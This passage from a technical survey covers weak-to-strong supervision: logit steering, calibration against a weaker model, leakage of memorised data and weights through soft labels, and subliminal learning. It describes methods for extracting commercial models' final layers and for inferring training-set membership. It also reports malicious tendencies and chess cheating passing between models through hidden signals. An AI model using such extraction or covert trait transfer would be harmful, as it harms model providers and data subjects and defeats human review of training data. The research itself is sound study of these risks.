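*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) avoids this by adding the same vector to the logits at every step. The method learns the vector from sampled outputs, without gradients, and it improved models on mathematics and reasoning tests. However, a fixed vector can't convey a weak supervisor's judgement of individual questions. On a yes/no task, it could correct a general tendency to answer "yes", but it would shift the logits by the same amount for every question.

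### How strongly to steer

A developer can multiply the shift by a number, α, before adding it. In the two-option example, α = 0.5 gives the second option 44% and α = 2 gives it 88%. When Liu and colleagues raised α from 0.2 to 2 on the misconception questions, answers became steadily more truthful, but they were most informative at 0.4. At higher values, the model declined to answer more often.

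*ProxyThinker* (2025) applies the formula to models that reason about images. Any α from 0.1 to 1 improved on the untuned model, while values near 1.5 performed about as well as the small tuned model alone. With the best α, a seven-billion-parameter guide raised the larger model to about the level of a 32-billion-parameter model trained directly for reasoning. This comparison slightly favors the guided model, because the best α was known only after testing.

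The small model's shift may also not suit the strong model well. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for long reasoning steered Qwen2.5-32B and improved its results on four mathematics datasets by an average of 26%. Training the small model further, on preferences between its own outputs and the large model's, increased the gain to 29%. Both figures compare the combination with the large model alone, so they don't show how much it improves on the small model alone.

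*Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) uses the large model's logits when training the small one. It warns against giving them too much weight, because the small model may then learn the large model's noise and learn too little from its own training data.

### Models with different vocabularies

Requiring a shared vocabulary rules out many pairs of models, because models often split words into tokens differently. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement by converting each model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte of text. The method finds every valid token sequence that matches the text so far, groups them by the byte that would come next, and adds up the probabilities in each group. All models then assign probabilities to the same set of bytes, so the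 proxy-tuning formula applies as before.

They used a tuned and an untuned OLMo2 model of one billion parameters to steer an untuned Llama 3.1 model of eight billion:

| Test | Untuned Llama 3.1 8B | Tuned OLMo2 1B | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 55.3% | 51.9% | 76.6% |
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 27.8% | 35.2% | 59.5% |
| Following instructions (win rate) | 0.9% | 33.5% | 33.5% |

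The mathematics result is the best evidence here that proxy-tuning can work as weak supervision. The tuned small model was slightly worse than the strong model, yet it raised the strong model's score by 21 points. The general-knowledge result is harder to interpret because the untuned model scored 27.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It probably failed because of the answer format, not because it lacked knowledge. Hayase and colleagues didn't compare the combination with a Llama model tuned directly in the same way, so PGR can't be calculated.

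Generating text one byte at a time is also slower. English tokens in their data averaged about 4.5 characters, so the models need several times as many steps. The method needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which commercial interfaces rarely provide.

### Correcting the strong model's confidence

A weak model may be less accurate than a strong one but better calibrated. For example, chat tuning often makes a language model more accurate but more overconfident than the pretrained model it started from. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the weaker model as a reference to correct the stronger one, without true labels or further training of either model.

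Suppose the strong model gives an event a probability of 10% in half of all cases and 70% in the other half. The reference always says 50%, and we know that it is calibrated. The strong model's probabilities average 40%, but the event must happen 50% of the time, so the strong model can't also be calibrated. The method then works in two steps:

1. It finds all the corrected values that are consistent with a calibrated reference. Here, these are all pairs of probabilities that average 50%.
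2. It picks the pair closest to the strong model's own probabilities. With squared error, this is 20% and 80%.

The correction reduces the mean squared error by 0.01 for any true frequencies in the two halves that average 50%. If they are 10% and 90%, for example, the strong model's mean squared distance from these frequencies falls from 0.02 to 0.01, even though the correction makes its predictions for the first half less accurate.

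Kong and colleagues prove a general version for squared error and similar losses. An improvement can be guaranteed exactly when the two models contradict each other, meaning that they can't both be calibrated. The improvement is at least the distance between the strong model's probabilities and the nearest ones consistent with the reference. The proof uses the same geometry as the misfit theorem of Charikar and colleagues, but here the consistent set must contain the truth if the reference is calibrated.

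The method does nothing when the strong model's predictions don't contradict the reference. If the strong model predicted 30% and 70% in the example, its average would match the reference's. The predictions could still be badly wrong, for instance if both true frequencies were 50%, but comparing them with the reference would not reveal the error.

The guarantee also weakens if the reference is miscalibrated. In the original example, if the event really happens 45% of the time, the correction gains nothing on average, and below 45% it does harm. In general, the gain is at least A − B√ε, where A is the guaranteed gain with a perfect reference, ε is the reference's calibration error, and B depends on how far the correction moves the strong model's probabilities.

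To use the method on real questions, Kong and colleagues ran the strong model and the reference model on unlabelled multiple-choice questions and recorded each model's answer and confidence, rounded to the nearest percentage point. They then computed a corrected answer and confidence for each answer-confidence pair the strong model had produced. After that, they could correct the strong model's output without running the reference model again.

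The experiments used eight-billion-parameter models from three families, with the pretrained version of each as the reference and the chat-tuned version as the strong model. The table compares the method's expected calibration error, in percentage points, with that of two simpler methods that adjust only the temperature. One fits the temperature to the reference's confidence on questions where both models agree, and the other fits it to true labels.

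| Test and model family | Accuracy of reference and strong model | Uncorrected | Kong and colleagues | Temperature from reference | Temperature from true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3 | 77.2%, 82.5% | 12.7 | 3.5 | 9.9 | 4.3 |
| General knowledge, Llama 3.1 | 65.4%, 70.9% | 25.3 | 13.4 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| General knowledge, Ministral 3 | 75.7%, 80.3% | 16.6 | 2.2 | 9.1 | 4.5 |
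| Common sense, Qwen3 | 83.2%, 82.8% | 13.6 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 2.7 |
| Common sense, Llama 3.1 | 71.3%, 78.3% | 21.0 | 10.5 | 7.4 | 4.7 |
| Common sense, Ministral 3 | 69.9%, 75.4% | 16.9 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 11.1 |

The correction removed between 47% and 87% of the calibration error. Accuracy changed by less than 0.2 percentage points, so the method corrects confidence but almost never changes the answer. With a substitute reference that gave every option the same probability, Qwen3's calibration error on general knowledge fell only from 12.7 to 11.5 points, so most of the improvement there came from information in the real reference.

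This method has a theoretical guarantee, but in practice fitting a temperature to the reference gave a lower squared error in four of the six tests and was far better calibrated for Llama on general knowledge. Kong and colleagues attribute the poor Llama results to a reference that gave unusually many low-confidence answers.

The experiments also cover only a mild form of weak supervision, because the reference model was the same size as the strong model and slightly more accurate on one test. The reference models answered directly, while the strong models wrote out their reasoning first, which may explain part of their overconfidence.

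A developer needs some reason to believe that the reference is better calibrated. Checking this took fewer than 200 true labels on average in eight of nine settings and 750 in the other. The experiments calculated confidence from the top 20 log probabilities, but the theory requires only an answer and a numerical confidence. The method might therefore work with black-box access, using a confidence written in the strong model's output. It would still be limited to tasks with few possible answers, because the amount of computation grows with the number of different outputs.

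### Steering and learning

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) distinguishes methods that change a model's parameters from methods that steer its outputs. Prompting, proxy-tuning and recalibration only steer outputs. Weak labels in a prompt affect the answer to that prompt, and proxy-tuning works only while the small models run alongside the strong one. Recalibration changes the answer and confidence after the strong model has produced them.

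Changing what the strong model learns requires training it. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) trains it on text generated using a similar comparison between weak models, which produces better text than a weak model would write alone. After training, the strong model can run without the weak ones.

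## What can soft labels reveal about the supervisor's training data and parameters?

Soft labels can reveal answers that a supervisor has memorised, even for examples the student never sees. If they are precise and numerous enough, they can also determine the supervisor's weights. This matters when the supervisor has learned from private data, for example when a company trains a small classifier on customer records and then uses it to label public text for a larger model.

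Leakage is hard to tell apart from ordinary learning. A student that answers an unseen question correctly may simply have learned the general rule. Behrens and Zdeborová (2026), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, rule this out by using data that has no rule:

1. They assign a random class to every item and train a teacher until it knows the classes by heart.
2. They train a student on the teacher's soft labels for some of these items.
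3. They test the student on the remaining items, which only the teacher has seen.

Hard labels would not help the student here, because each class was drawn independently, so the correct classes of some items contain no information about the others. If the student beats chance on the held-out items, the information must have come from the probabilities in the soft labels.

### Answers to items the student never saw

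In the simplest case, the items are points on a plane. Students trained on soft labels classified about 50% of the held-out points correctly. Students trained on the classes alone got about 30%, which reflects guessing among a small number of classes. In a version with 20 classes, where students saw 60% of the points, accuracy was about 66% with soft labels and 6% without.

Behrens and Zdeborová also tested GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Each example paired a sequence of three random numbers with one of 1,000 classes chosen at random, so chance accuracy was 0.1%. The teacher memorised 6,000 of these examples, and students of the same size trained on its soft labels at a temperature of 20.

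| Share of sequences the student saw | Held-out sequences | Accuracy on them | Answers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4,800 | 21% | About 1,020 |
| 50% | 3,000 | 52% | About 1,570 |
| 80% | 1,200 | 65% | About 780 |

The student in the first row trained on 1,200 sequences and recovered the answers to almost 1,200 others. No student recovered all the answers in any of the settings Behrens and Zdeborová tried.

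These experiments show that leakage is possible, but not how common it is. The sequences were artificial, and the student and teacher were copies of the same pretrained model. An earlier workshop paper, Behrens (2025), *Knowledge Distillation for Random Data*, reports the same effect with randomised real-world data. It also found leakage when students learned from the similarities between the teacher's internal representations of items instead of from its logits.

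### How soft labels can determine the weights

A linear classifier shows why answers leak. Suppose the supervisor has two weights, w₁ and w₂. Its logit for an item with features (x₁, x₂) is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it answers "yes" if the logit is positive. It has memorised three items:

| Features | Logit | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | Yes |
| (0, 1) | −1 | No |
| (1, 1) | 1 | Yes |

The logits for the first two items are the weights themselves, 2 and −1. Adding them gives the third logit, 1, and so the third answer, "yes". The decisions on the first two items show only that w₁ is positive and w₂ is negative. Weights of 1 and −2 would produce the same two decisions but a "no" for the third item.

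The same reasoning works for larger classifiers. Suppose the supervisor has 1,000 weights and has memorised random answers to 1,250 items. Logits for 1,000 of the items give 1,000 equations in the 1,000 unknown weights. If the items are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, the equations have exactly one solution, and the resulting weights determine the other 250 answers. Probabilities work just as well, because they determine the logits.

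Yes/no decisions on the same 1,000 items give only 1,000 inequalities, which many sets of weights satisfy. Since the answers were random, a student with these decisions can only guess on the remaining 250. A developer who can query the supervisor on other inputs can narrow the weights down further, but each decision supplies at most one bit.

To recover a linear teacher completely, the student must see at least as many independent items as the teacher has weights. A two-class linear classifier can memorise random answers to only about two items per weight, so a student that sees fewer than half of the memorised items can't fully recover the teacher. Behrens and Zdeborová tested the predicted threshold with 1,600 weights and a student that saw 80% of the items. In theory, full recovery should start at 2,000 memorised items, because the student would then see 1,600. In the experiment, accuracy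 on the held-out items reached 99% at about 2,016. With fewer memorised items, the leakage was partial and grew as the student saw more of them.

More classes make the student's task easier because it has to see a smaller share of the items the teacher has memorised. A linear classifier with 50 classes has 50 weights per feature, but each soft label also gives one equation per class, so the student needs the same number of items. The number of items the teacher can memorise grew roughly in proportion to C/log C in tests with C = 2 to 50 classes. By this estimate, the share the student has to see is about a quarter as large with 50 classes as with five.

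### Networks with a hidden layer

In a neural network with a hidden layer, having enough equations doesn't guarantee that training will find the teacher's weights. Behrens and Zdeborová used networks with 1,000 inputs, 500 hidden units and 100 classes, which have about 550,000 weights. The student trained on 65% of the items the teacher had memorised. When the teacher had memorised 100,000 items, the student's accuracy levelled off, then suddenly jumped to 100% on both its training items and the held-out ones. From then on, it gave the same answers as the teacher on every input.

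With 50,000 memorised items, the student didn't make this jump. A shortage of information probably doesn't explain the failure, because the soft labels contained about 3.2 million independent numbers, nearly six times as many as the network has weights. The student seems to have memorised the soft labels one by one instead of finding the function that produced them. Its accuracy was close to that of a control student whose soft labels had been shuffled among items of the same class, which keeps the correct class most probable but breaks the link between each item and its other probabilities.

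Students that memorise soft labels without ever matching the teacher's function often still beat chance on held-out items, because the soft labels for some items contain a little information about the others.

In one test in this series that is relevant to a weak supervisor and a strong student, Behrens and Zdeborová kept the teacher at 500 hidden units and varied the student from 100 to 2,000. Where leakage was partial, the smallest students recovered the most held-out answers. Larger ones generally recovered fewer, although students with 250 and 1,000 units did about equally well when they saw 30% of the items. This suggests that a student with more capacity than its supervisor may absorb less of what the supervisor memorised, perhaps because it can fit each soft label separately. But the larger students were only wider, and lacked the pretraining and better knowledge of the task that are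 a strong student's main advantages.

### Temperature and surpassing the teacher

Raising the temperature enlarges small differences between the supervisor's confident labels enough for the student to learn from them, as in the digit experiments of Hinton and colleagues. Some of those differences come from training data the supervisor has memorised, so temperature also affects how much of that data the labels leak.

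Temperature scaling offers no protection against someone who has the exact soft labels and knows the temperature. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) point out in *Students Parrot Their Teachers* that such a person can undo the scaling. The temperature matters mainly when the labels stay private and others can see only the trained student.

Behrens and Zdeborová also studied a task that does have a rule, modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a 12-hour clock (9 + 5 = 2). Networks trained on part of the addition table often memorise it first and learn the rule only much later, which is known as grokking. The researchers stopped training teachers at different points in this process and trained students on the teachers' soft labels.

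| Teacher | Student at high temperature | Student at low temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Has mostly memorised its examples | Reproduces the memorised function and fails to learn the rule | Can learn the rule and surpass the teacher |
| Has learned the rule | Learns the rule quickly, even from 30% of the teacher's examples | Learns the rule slowly, as the teacher did |

At high temperature, students of memorising teachers did better on sums the teacher had memorised than on sums new to both teacher and student. The soft labels transferred the memorised answers but not the rule, and they kept the student from finding the rule by itself. At low temperature, the point at which the researchers stopped training the teacher made no difference, because the labels were almost hard and the student learned from the answers alone.

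This resembles the trade-off between imitating and surpassing a supervisor in the experiments of Burns and colleagues. A detailed soft label helps if the supervisor's function is worth copying, and can hold the student back if it isn't. However, the low-temperature students here learned from a teacher that had memorised the correct sums, so its most probable classes were true labels. A weak supervisor gets some new questions wrong, and lowering the temperature makes it confident in those wrong answers. The teachers here were also weak only because the researchers had stopped their training early, not because they had less capacity than their students.

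### Removing the smallest probabilities

Information about held-out items is spread over the whole soft label. In one experiment with 100 classes and a temperature of 20, Behrens and Zdeborová set the smallest probabilities in every soft label to zero. Zeroing just one of the 100 made the results much worse in cases where the student would otherwise have recovered the teacher, and zeroing 10 or 50 made them worse still.

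They then removed information about a single class in two different ways:

- **From the other items' labels:** They set the class's probability to zero in the soft labels of every item from another class. Held-out accuracy on that class collapsed, while accuracy on the other classes stayed almost normal.
- **From the student's items:** They removed every item of that class from the student's data but left its probabilities in the other items' labels. The student still recognised held-out items of the class with high accuracy.

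The second result resembles one from Hinton and colleagues, whose student recognised handwritten 3s even though it had seen none in training. The probabilities in that experiment reflected how much other digits resemble a 3, but the classes here are random, so the probabilities can only reflect how this particular teacher stored its answers.

Behrens and Zdeborová suggest that keeping only the few largest probabilities, a common way to save space, may stop memorised information from reaching the student. Their test probably exaggerates the effect. At temperature 20, the 100 probabilities average 0.01 and even the smallest may not be far below that, so setting one to zero is a substantial change. It also gives the student a false target, as truncated labels generally do. A training loss that skipped the missing classes would avoid the false target, and the remaining probabilities might still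 reveal a good deal. A later section covers whether such limits on the output protect a supervisor in practice.

### Memorised text

Evidence from natural text is more reassuring, although it comes from large teachers and small students. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher on a million passages of web text, then trained a smaller student on the same passages with the teacher's soft labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned a second copy of the small model on the text itself. They counted a passage as memorised if a model reproduced its second 50 tokens exactly when given the first 50.

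| Models (teacher, student) | Memorised by teacher | By small model trained on the text | By small model trained on soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (12 billion parameters, 1.4 billion) | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| OLMo-2 (7 billion, 1 billion) | 8.90% | 0.40% | 0.09% |
| Qwen-3 (8 billion, 1.7 billion) | 3.45% | 0.86% | 0.26% |

Most of what the Pythia student memorised was easy text, such as highly compressible passages, which the small model also memorised when trained on the text without a teacher. To isolate what came from the teacher, Borkar and colleagues looked at 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised but this small model had not. The student trained on soft labels memorised 18 of them (0.9%).

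Hard labels passed on more of the teacher-only passages than soft labels did. The researchers gave the teacher the first 50 tokens of each passage, had it write a continuation, and trained another student on the results. This student memorised as much text overall as the soft-label student, 0.07%, but by the researchers' calculation it inherited 2.7 times as many teacher-only passages. That was still only 50 of the 1,955, or 2.6%.

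Hard labels leaked text here but not in the experiments on random data, because a hard label here is about 200 tokens of text rather than a choice between classes. The openings came from the teacher's own training data, so whenever the teacher had memorised what came next, its continuation contained that passage word for word. A supervisor that answers only "yes" or "no" can't leak text in this way. The student trained on soft labels also saw every passage during training, so the experiment measures how well it memorises those passages, rather than whether soft labels reveal text it hasn't seen.

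Mäcking and Regneri (2026) studied unseen text in *Investigating Memorization in Language Models Trained via Knowledge Distillation*. When teacher and student trained on different data, distillation substantially reduced memorisation and made the student forget previously memorised sequences faster, but teachers could still leak memorised content to students whose training data didn't contain it. This is some evidence that something like the random-data result also occurs in ordinary language models.

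A similar problem arises when a teacher's training data includes test questions, because a student could inherit an inflated score without seeing the test. Luo et al. (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?*, found that distillation largely removes this advantage in classification tasks, with rare exceptions. The advantage became more significant when they made the training data less similar to the test.

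It isn't clear how far these results apply to a weak supervisor. Borkar and colleagues attribute the reduction to the student's limited capacity. Training on the text itself forces a small model to give high probability to passages it predicts poorly, whereas a soft label lets it stay uncertain where it can't match the teacher. A strong student could match a weak supervisor's confidence much more easily, so this protection might disappear. But larger models tend to memorise more of their training data, so a weak supervisor may have less memorised data to leak.

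### Whether an example was in the training data

Membership inference means working out whether a particular example was in a model's training data. This reveals less than recovering the example itself, but membership can be sensitive, for instance if everyone in the data is a patient at the same clinic. Jagielski and colleagues tested whether distillation prevents membership inference. They trained teachers on one set of examples and students on the teachers' soft labels for another set.

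On average, membership was harder to infer from the student than from the teacher, but some examples got almost no protection. For 5% of examples in a dataset of small photographs, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points. For the same share of examples, it fell by less than 4 points on a dataset of hospital records and less than 5 points on a dataset of purchases.

Soft labels can reveal whether a teacher trained on a particular example, even when the labels are for completely different examples. In one case, researchers used the soft labels for ten other images to tell whether the teacher had trained on a photograph of a red parrot. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 50% for guessing. Only two of the ten images showed birds. Most of the others had similar red colours, and a teacher that had trained on the parrot gave them a slightly higher probability of being a bird.

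Labels leaked more about the teacher's training data when the teacher was uncertain. Jagielski and colleagues had a teacher trained on ten classes label photographs from 100 other classes. This made it easier to infer whether an example was in the teacher's training data, although the resulting student was less accurate (85% against 88%). When they selected images by how spread out the teacher's probabilities were, leakage rose steadily with the spread. This could matter for weak supervisors, which are often uncertain, but the experiment varied the images, not the teacher's ability.

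There is less evidence on how hard labels compare. Membership inference is possible from hard labels alone, and Jagielski and colleagues cite earlier attacks that used only a model's decisions, usually on altered copies of the target example. Their closest test to hard labels used a temperature of 0.1, which turns a label of 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.98 and 0.02. These nearly hard labels reduced the leakage but did not eliminate it. With the attack set to wrongly flag one in 1,000 examples that were not in the training data, it correctly identified about four times as many members at temperature 4 as at 0.1.

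Borkar and colleagues found the opposite effect, with higher temperatures reducing memorisation. The results may conflict because the two measures are different. To reproduce a passage, a student has to get 50 tokens in a row exactly right, and flatter labels make it less certain of each one. Membership inference can use small shifts in probability that never change an answer, and a higher temperature makes those shifts easier for the student to learn.

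These attacks assume an attacker who already has the target example and knows the student's training data. The main attack also required training 100 comparison models, and the attack that used only soft labels for other examples required 4,000. Jagielski and colleagues call this second attack generally impractical and use it to explain why membership leaks. The results are best read as a worst-case estimate, and the experiments again did not pair weak teachers with strong students.

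### What the training data was about

Outputs can also reveal general facts about the supervisor's training data. Kocher and colleagues applied their logit comparison to a model fine-tuned on invented facts about cake baking and program comments. On ordinary web text, the fine-tuned model gave higher logits than the original to words such as "culinary" and "bakery", even when the text was unrelated to baking. The method could separate the baking words from the programming words. It also picked up a group of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. In another test, it found words related to about a third of the biases that researchers had planted in a set of models.

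The comparison requires logits for the whole vocabulary from both models. A developer who shares the full outputs of a supervisor fine-tuned from an open-weight model could give recipients the logits they need. A soft label for a few classes contains much less information, because it shows only the relative probabilities of the permitted answers.

A supervisor that writes free text can still reveal information about its training data when its probabilities are hidden. Huang and colleagues estimated confidential statistics about the conversations used to fine-tune medical chatbots, such as the share of female patients or of patients with a digestive disorder. For chatbots trained to write both sides of the conversation, they got good estimates by generating many conversations and counting how often the property appeared. A supervisor limited to a fixed set of labels has far less opportunity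 to reproduce such patterns.

### Parameters of commercial models

Logits can reveal part of a commercial model's weights. A language model's final layer turns a list of internal numbers into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The length of that list is the model's width, often a few thousand, while the vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens. The logits can therefore vary in only as many independent ways as there are numbers in the list, so anyone who collects enough of them can work out the width.

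Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, demonstrated this on models that customers could reach only through an interface. Their results were:

| Model | What they recovered | Cost of queries |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ada and babbage | The whole final layer, and widths of 1,024 and 2,048 | Under $20 |
| OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo | The exact width, which they did not publish | Under $200 |
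| OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo | The whole final layer (estimated, not carried out) | Under $2,000 |

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently estimated for less than $1,000 that gpt-3.5-turbo has a width of about 4,096. They also showed that a single full set of output probabilities can identify which model produced it.

Carlini and colleagues told the affected providers about the attack and got OpenAI's approval before extracting the layers. They deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive.

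The final layer is a small part of a large model, and the attack recovers it only up to a linear transformation because the layer's inputs remain hidden. The attack doesn't yield a working copy of the model or its training data. A soft label for a classification task would reveal even less about such a model. Ten probabilities can vary in at most nine independent ways, so an attacker can't tell from them whether the model's width is 1,024 or 4,096.

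A weak supervisor can be more exposed than a commercial model. Developers often build a classifier by adding a new final layer to an open-weight model and training only that layer on their own data. Anyone can download the other layers and compute the final layer's inputs, as in the linear example with known features. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2021, cited by Carlini and colleagues) extracted the private final layer of a model whose other layers were public. With 2,048 features and two classes, exact soft labels for about 2,049 independent examples would determine the new layer, including its bias term, and therefore the answer to every example the layer had memorised.

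## Can a supervisor's unrelated traits pass to the student?

A student can pick up a preference or habit from a teacher's outputs even when those outputs are unrelated to it. Researchers call this subliminal learning. The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model, which is impossible if they differ in size. The few experiments with models of different sizes suggest that the effect is much weaker between them, though it doesn't always disappear.

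Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in *Nature* in 2026, in *Language Models Transmit Behavioural Traits through Hidden Signals in Data*. Their main experiment had three steps:

1. They gave a model a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) which told it that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers.
2. They discarded any output that referred to the trait.
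3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the remaining numbers, without the system prompt.

The copy then named owls as its favourite animal more often. Other traits, including malicious tendencies, passed to students in the same way. Computer code and written-out reasoning also transmitted traits, but numbers had the strongest effect. Nature Asia's summary gives a GPT-4.1 teacher with a GPT-4.1 student as an example of a suitable pair. It adds that the mechanism was still unclear and that favourite animals and trees are simplistic traits.

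Subliminal learning is harder to notice than a bias that shows in the labels. A weak supervisor that favours long replies will mark them as better, and the student will learn this like any other consistent mistake. A person who reads the labels could notice that bias, but would not see a preference for owls in a list of numbers.

### Why a shared starting point helps

Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, both starting at 0. Its liking for owls is w₁, and its answer to an unrelated question is w₁ + w₂. Training one copy, the teacher, to like owls moves its weights to (3, 0), which also changes its answer to the unrelated question from 0 to 3. A second copy, the student, starts at (0, 0) and is trained to give the teacher's answer of 3. Both weights affect the answer equally, so training raises them equally, to (1.5, 1.5). The student now has half the teacher's liking for owls, though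 it was trained only on the unrelated question.

If a different model computed its answer to the unrelated question as w₂ − w₁, training the student to answer 3 would move its weights to (−1.5, 1.5) and reduce its preference for owls.

Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gives formulas for the general case. Let Δ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J(x) contain the derivatives of the model's outputs on input x with respect to its weights. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about J(x)Δ. With squared loss, the student's first training step then points in the direction d = E[J(x)ᵀJ(x)]Δ, where E is the average over inputs. It follows that:

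d·Δ = E‖J(x)Δ‖² ≥ 0

The student's first step moves it partly in the direction of the teacher's change, unless that change had no first-order effect on the outputs the student sees, in which case the step can be at right angles to it. Cross-entropy on soft labels gives a similar result. Sampled labels have the same average gradient as soft labels, so the argument also applies to them, but with more noise.

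The argument applies to one small step and doesn't determine how much of the trait the student acquires. Madl measured this in a small digit classifier, using a design by Cloud and colleagues. The classifier has extra outputs with no assigned meaning, and the teacher trains only on the ten digit outputs. A student with the same random starting weights then learns to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of pure noise. The student recognises digits well above chance, although it was never trained on digit images or labels. The angle between the student's first step and the teacher's change predicted how well each student did, with a rank correlation of about 0.95.

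### Transfer between different base models

Cloud and colleagues found that training a Qwen model on numbers from a GPT-4.1 model that preferred owls did not make the Qwen model prefer owls. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found that a skill did not transfer either. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to count letters and fine-tuned Nemotron-3-Nano, a 30-billion-parameter model from another family, on the Qwen model's answers to unrelated questions. After this fine-tuning, Nemotron counted letters correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% for a control trained on answers from an ordinary Qwen model. Training Nemotron directly on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

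Even when the training data is chosen to suit the student, a trait passes much less readily between different models than between copies of the same model. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) had owl-loving versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models write 40,000 number sequences each. Each student trained on the 10,000 sequences that best fitted the owl prompt according to the student's own probabilities. Students named owls in 7% to 29% of their answers when the teacher was the same model, and in 0.8% to 2.1% in the six pairs of different models.

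However, a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested Pythia, a family of open models that includes versions with different starting weights or a different order of training data. Their teachers favored a particular animal and generated number sequences for the students. Tang and colleagues counted a run as a success only if the student gave that animal a higher probability than every control student did.

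| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

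Every row contains far more successes than chance would produce. For the two sizes, 1,703 runs succeeded, while chance would produce more than 401 successes only 5% of the time. The median gain was small without shared starting weights, but a few runs gained much more, including one that gained 45 points between the two sizes. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text, so a normal training run would probably transfer less.

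### Top 32 probabilities or sampled tokens

Dubiński and colleagues made the clearest comparison of label types in October 2026. They wanted a skill that no language model could already have, so they created a small neural network with random weights. It turns four whole numbers into four others and has 420 parameters. They then proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a Qwen model, the teacher, on 50,000 examples of the network's inputs and outputs.
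2. The teacher extended 250,000 short lists of words and answered 10,000 general instructions.
3. The researchers removed every text that contained a digit or a word from the task's prompt.
4. They trained one copy of the original Qwen on the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each position, with their probabilities, and another copy on the sampled text alone.

They also removed digits, number words and task words from the 32 probabilities and rescaled the rest to add up to 1, so the students got no direct information about the teacher's preferences among numbers.

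The score is R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that a model's predictions explain. Always predicting the average output gives 0, and perfect predictions give 1. The teacher scored 0.92, the student trained on probabilities scored 0.38, and the student trained on sampled tokens scored 0.00. A linear formula fitted to the true examples scored 0.27, so the student trained on probabilities had probably learned some of the network's non-linear behaviour.

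This was the best result from three random networks. Students for the other two reached 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the linear formulas for those networks (0.27 and 0.26). There is therefore only weak evidence that the students learned more than a rough linear version of the task, but all three did clearly better than answering with the average.

Even the student trained on sampled tokens learned the format of the answers, though not how to calculate them. It always answered with four whole numbers, whereas the original Qwen did so on only 0.1% of questions.

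In a second experiment, sampled tokens were enough to transfer a skill. The task was to count how often a letter occurs in a list of 11 to 13 words, which Qwen could already do 27.3% of the time. The teacher learned the task and then answered 11,000 unrelated instructions. The researchers removed anything about letters or spelling and trained the student on the text of the remaining answers.

| Task and weights trained | Student before | Student, sampled tokens | Student, top 32 probabilities | Teacher |
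|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network (R²), attention layers | Almost no valid answers | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Letter counting, all layers | 27.3% | 44.1% | Not tested | 97.6% |
| Letter counting, attention layers | 27.3% | 59.8% | Not tested | 95.2% |

A control student trained on an ordinary Qwen's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%, so the improvement must come from the teacher's training. In all these runs, the researchers used LoRA, which leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The student closed almost half the gap to its teacher when they added these weights only to the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, and about a quarter when they added them to all layers.

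Probabilities can therefore carry more than sampled tokens do, but withholding them doesn't stop traits from passing to the student. The two tasks may differ because the letter-counting student already had part of the skill and only needed to strengthen it. A strong student is in a similar position, because weak supervision relies on abilities the student already has.

More data can partly make up for missing probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues also used number sequences to transfer a teacher's habit of answering in French when the prompt contained a female name. Students trained on probabilities for 90,000 sequences answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and never on others. A student trained only on sampled tokens peaked at 17.0% and finished training at 8.5%, but it needed 4.5 million sequences, 50 times as many. The factor of 50 is only a rough guide because the runs also differed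 in how the researchers made the teacher and trained the student. A tendency to cheat at chess transferred through probabilities over number tokens. Students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

### Token entanglement

One of several proposed explanations for how numbers can convey a liking for owls is token entanglement, which *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) attributes to Zur and colleagues. A model's vocabulary is much larger than its width, so it can't change every token's logit independently. Suppose the output vectors for "087" and "owl" have length 1 and a cosine of 0.2. If training shifts the model's internal state along the "087" vector far enough to raise the logit of "087" by 1, the logit of "owl" also rises by 0.2.

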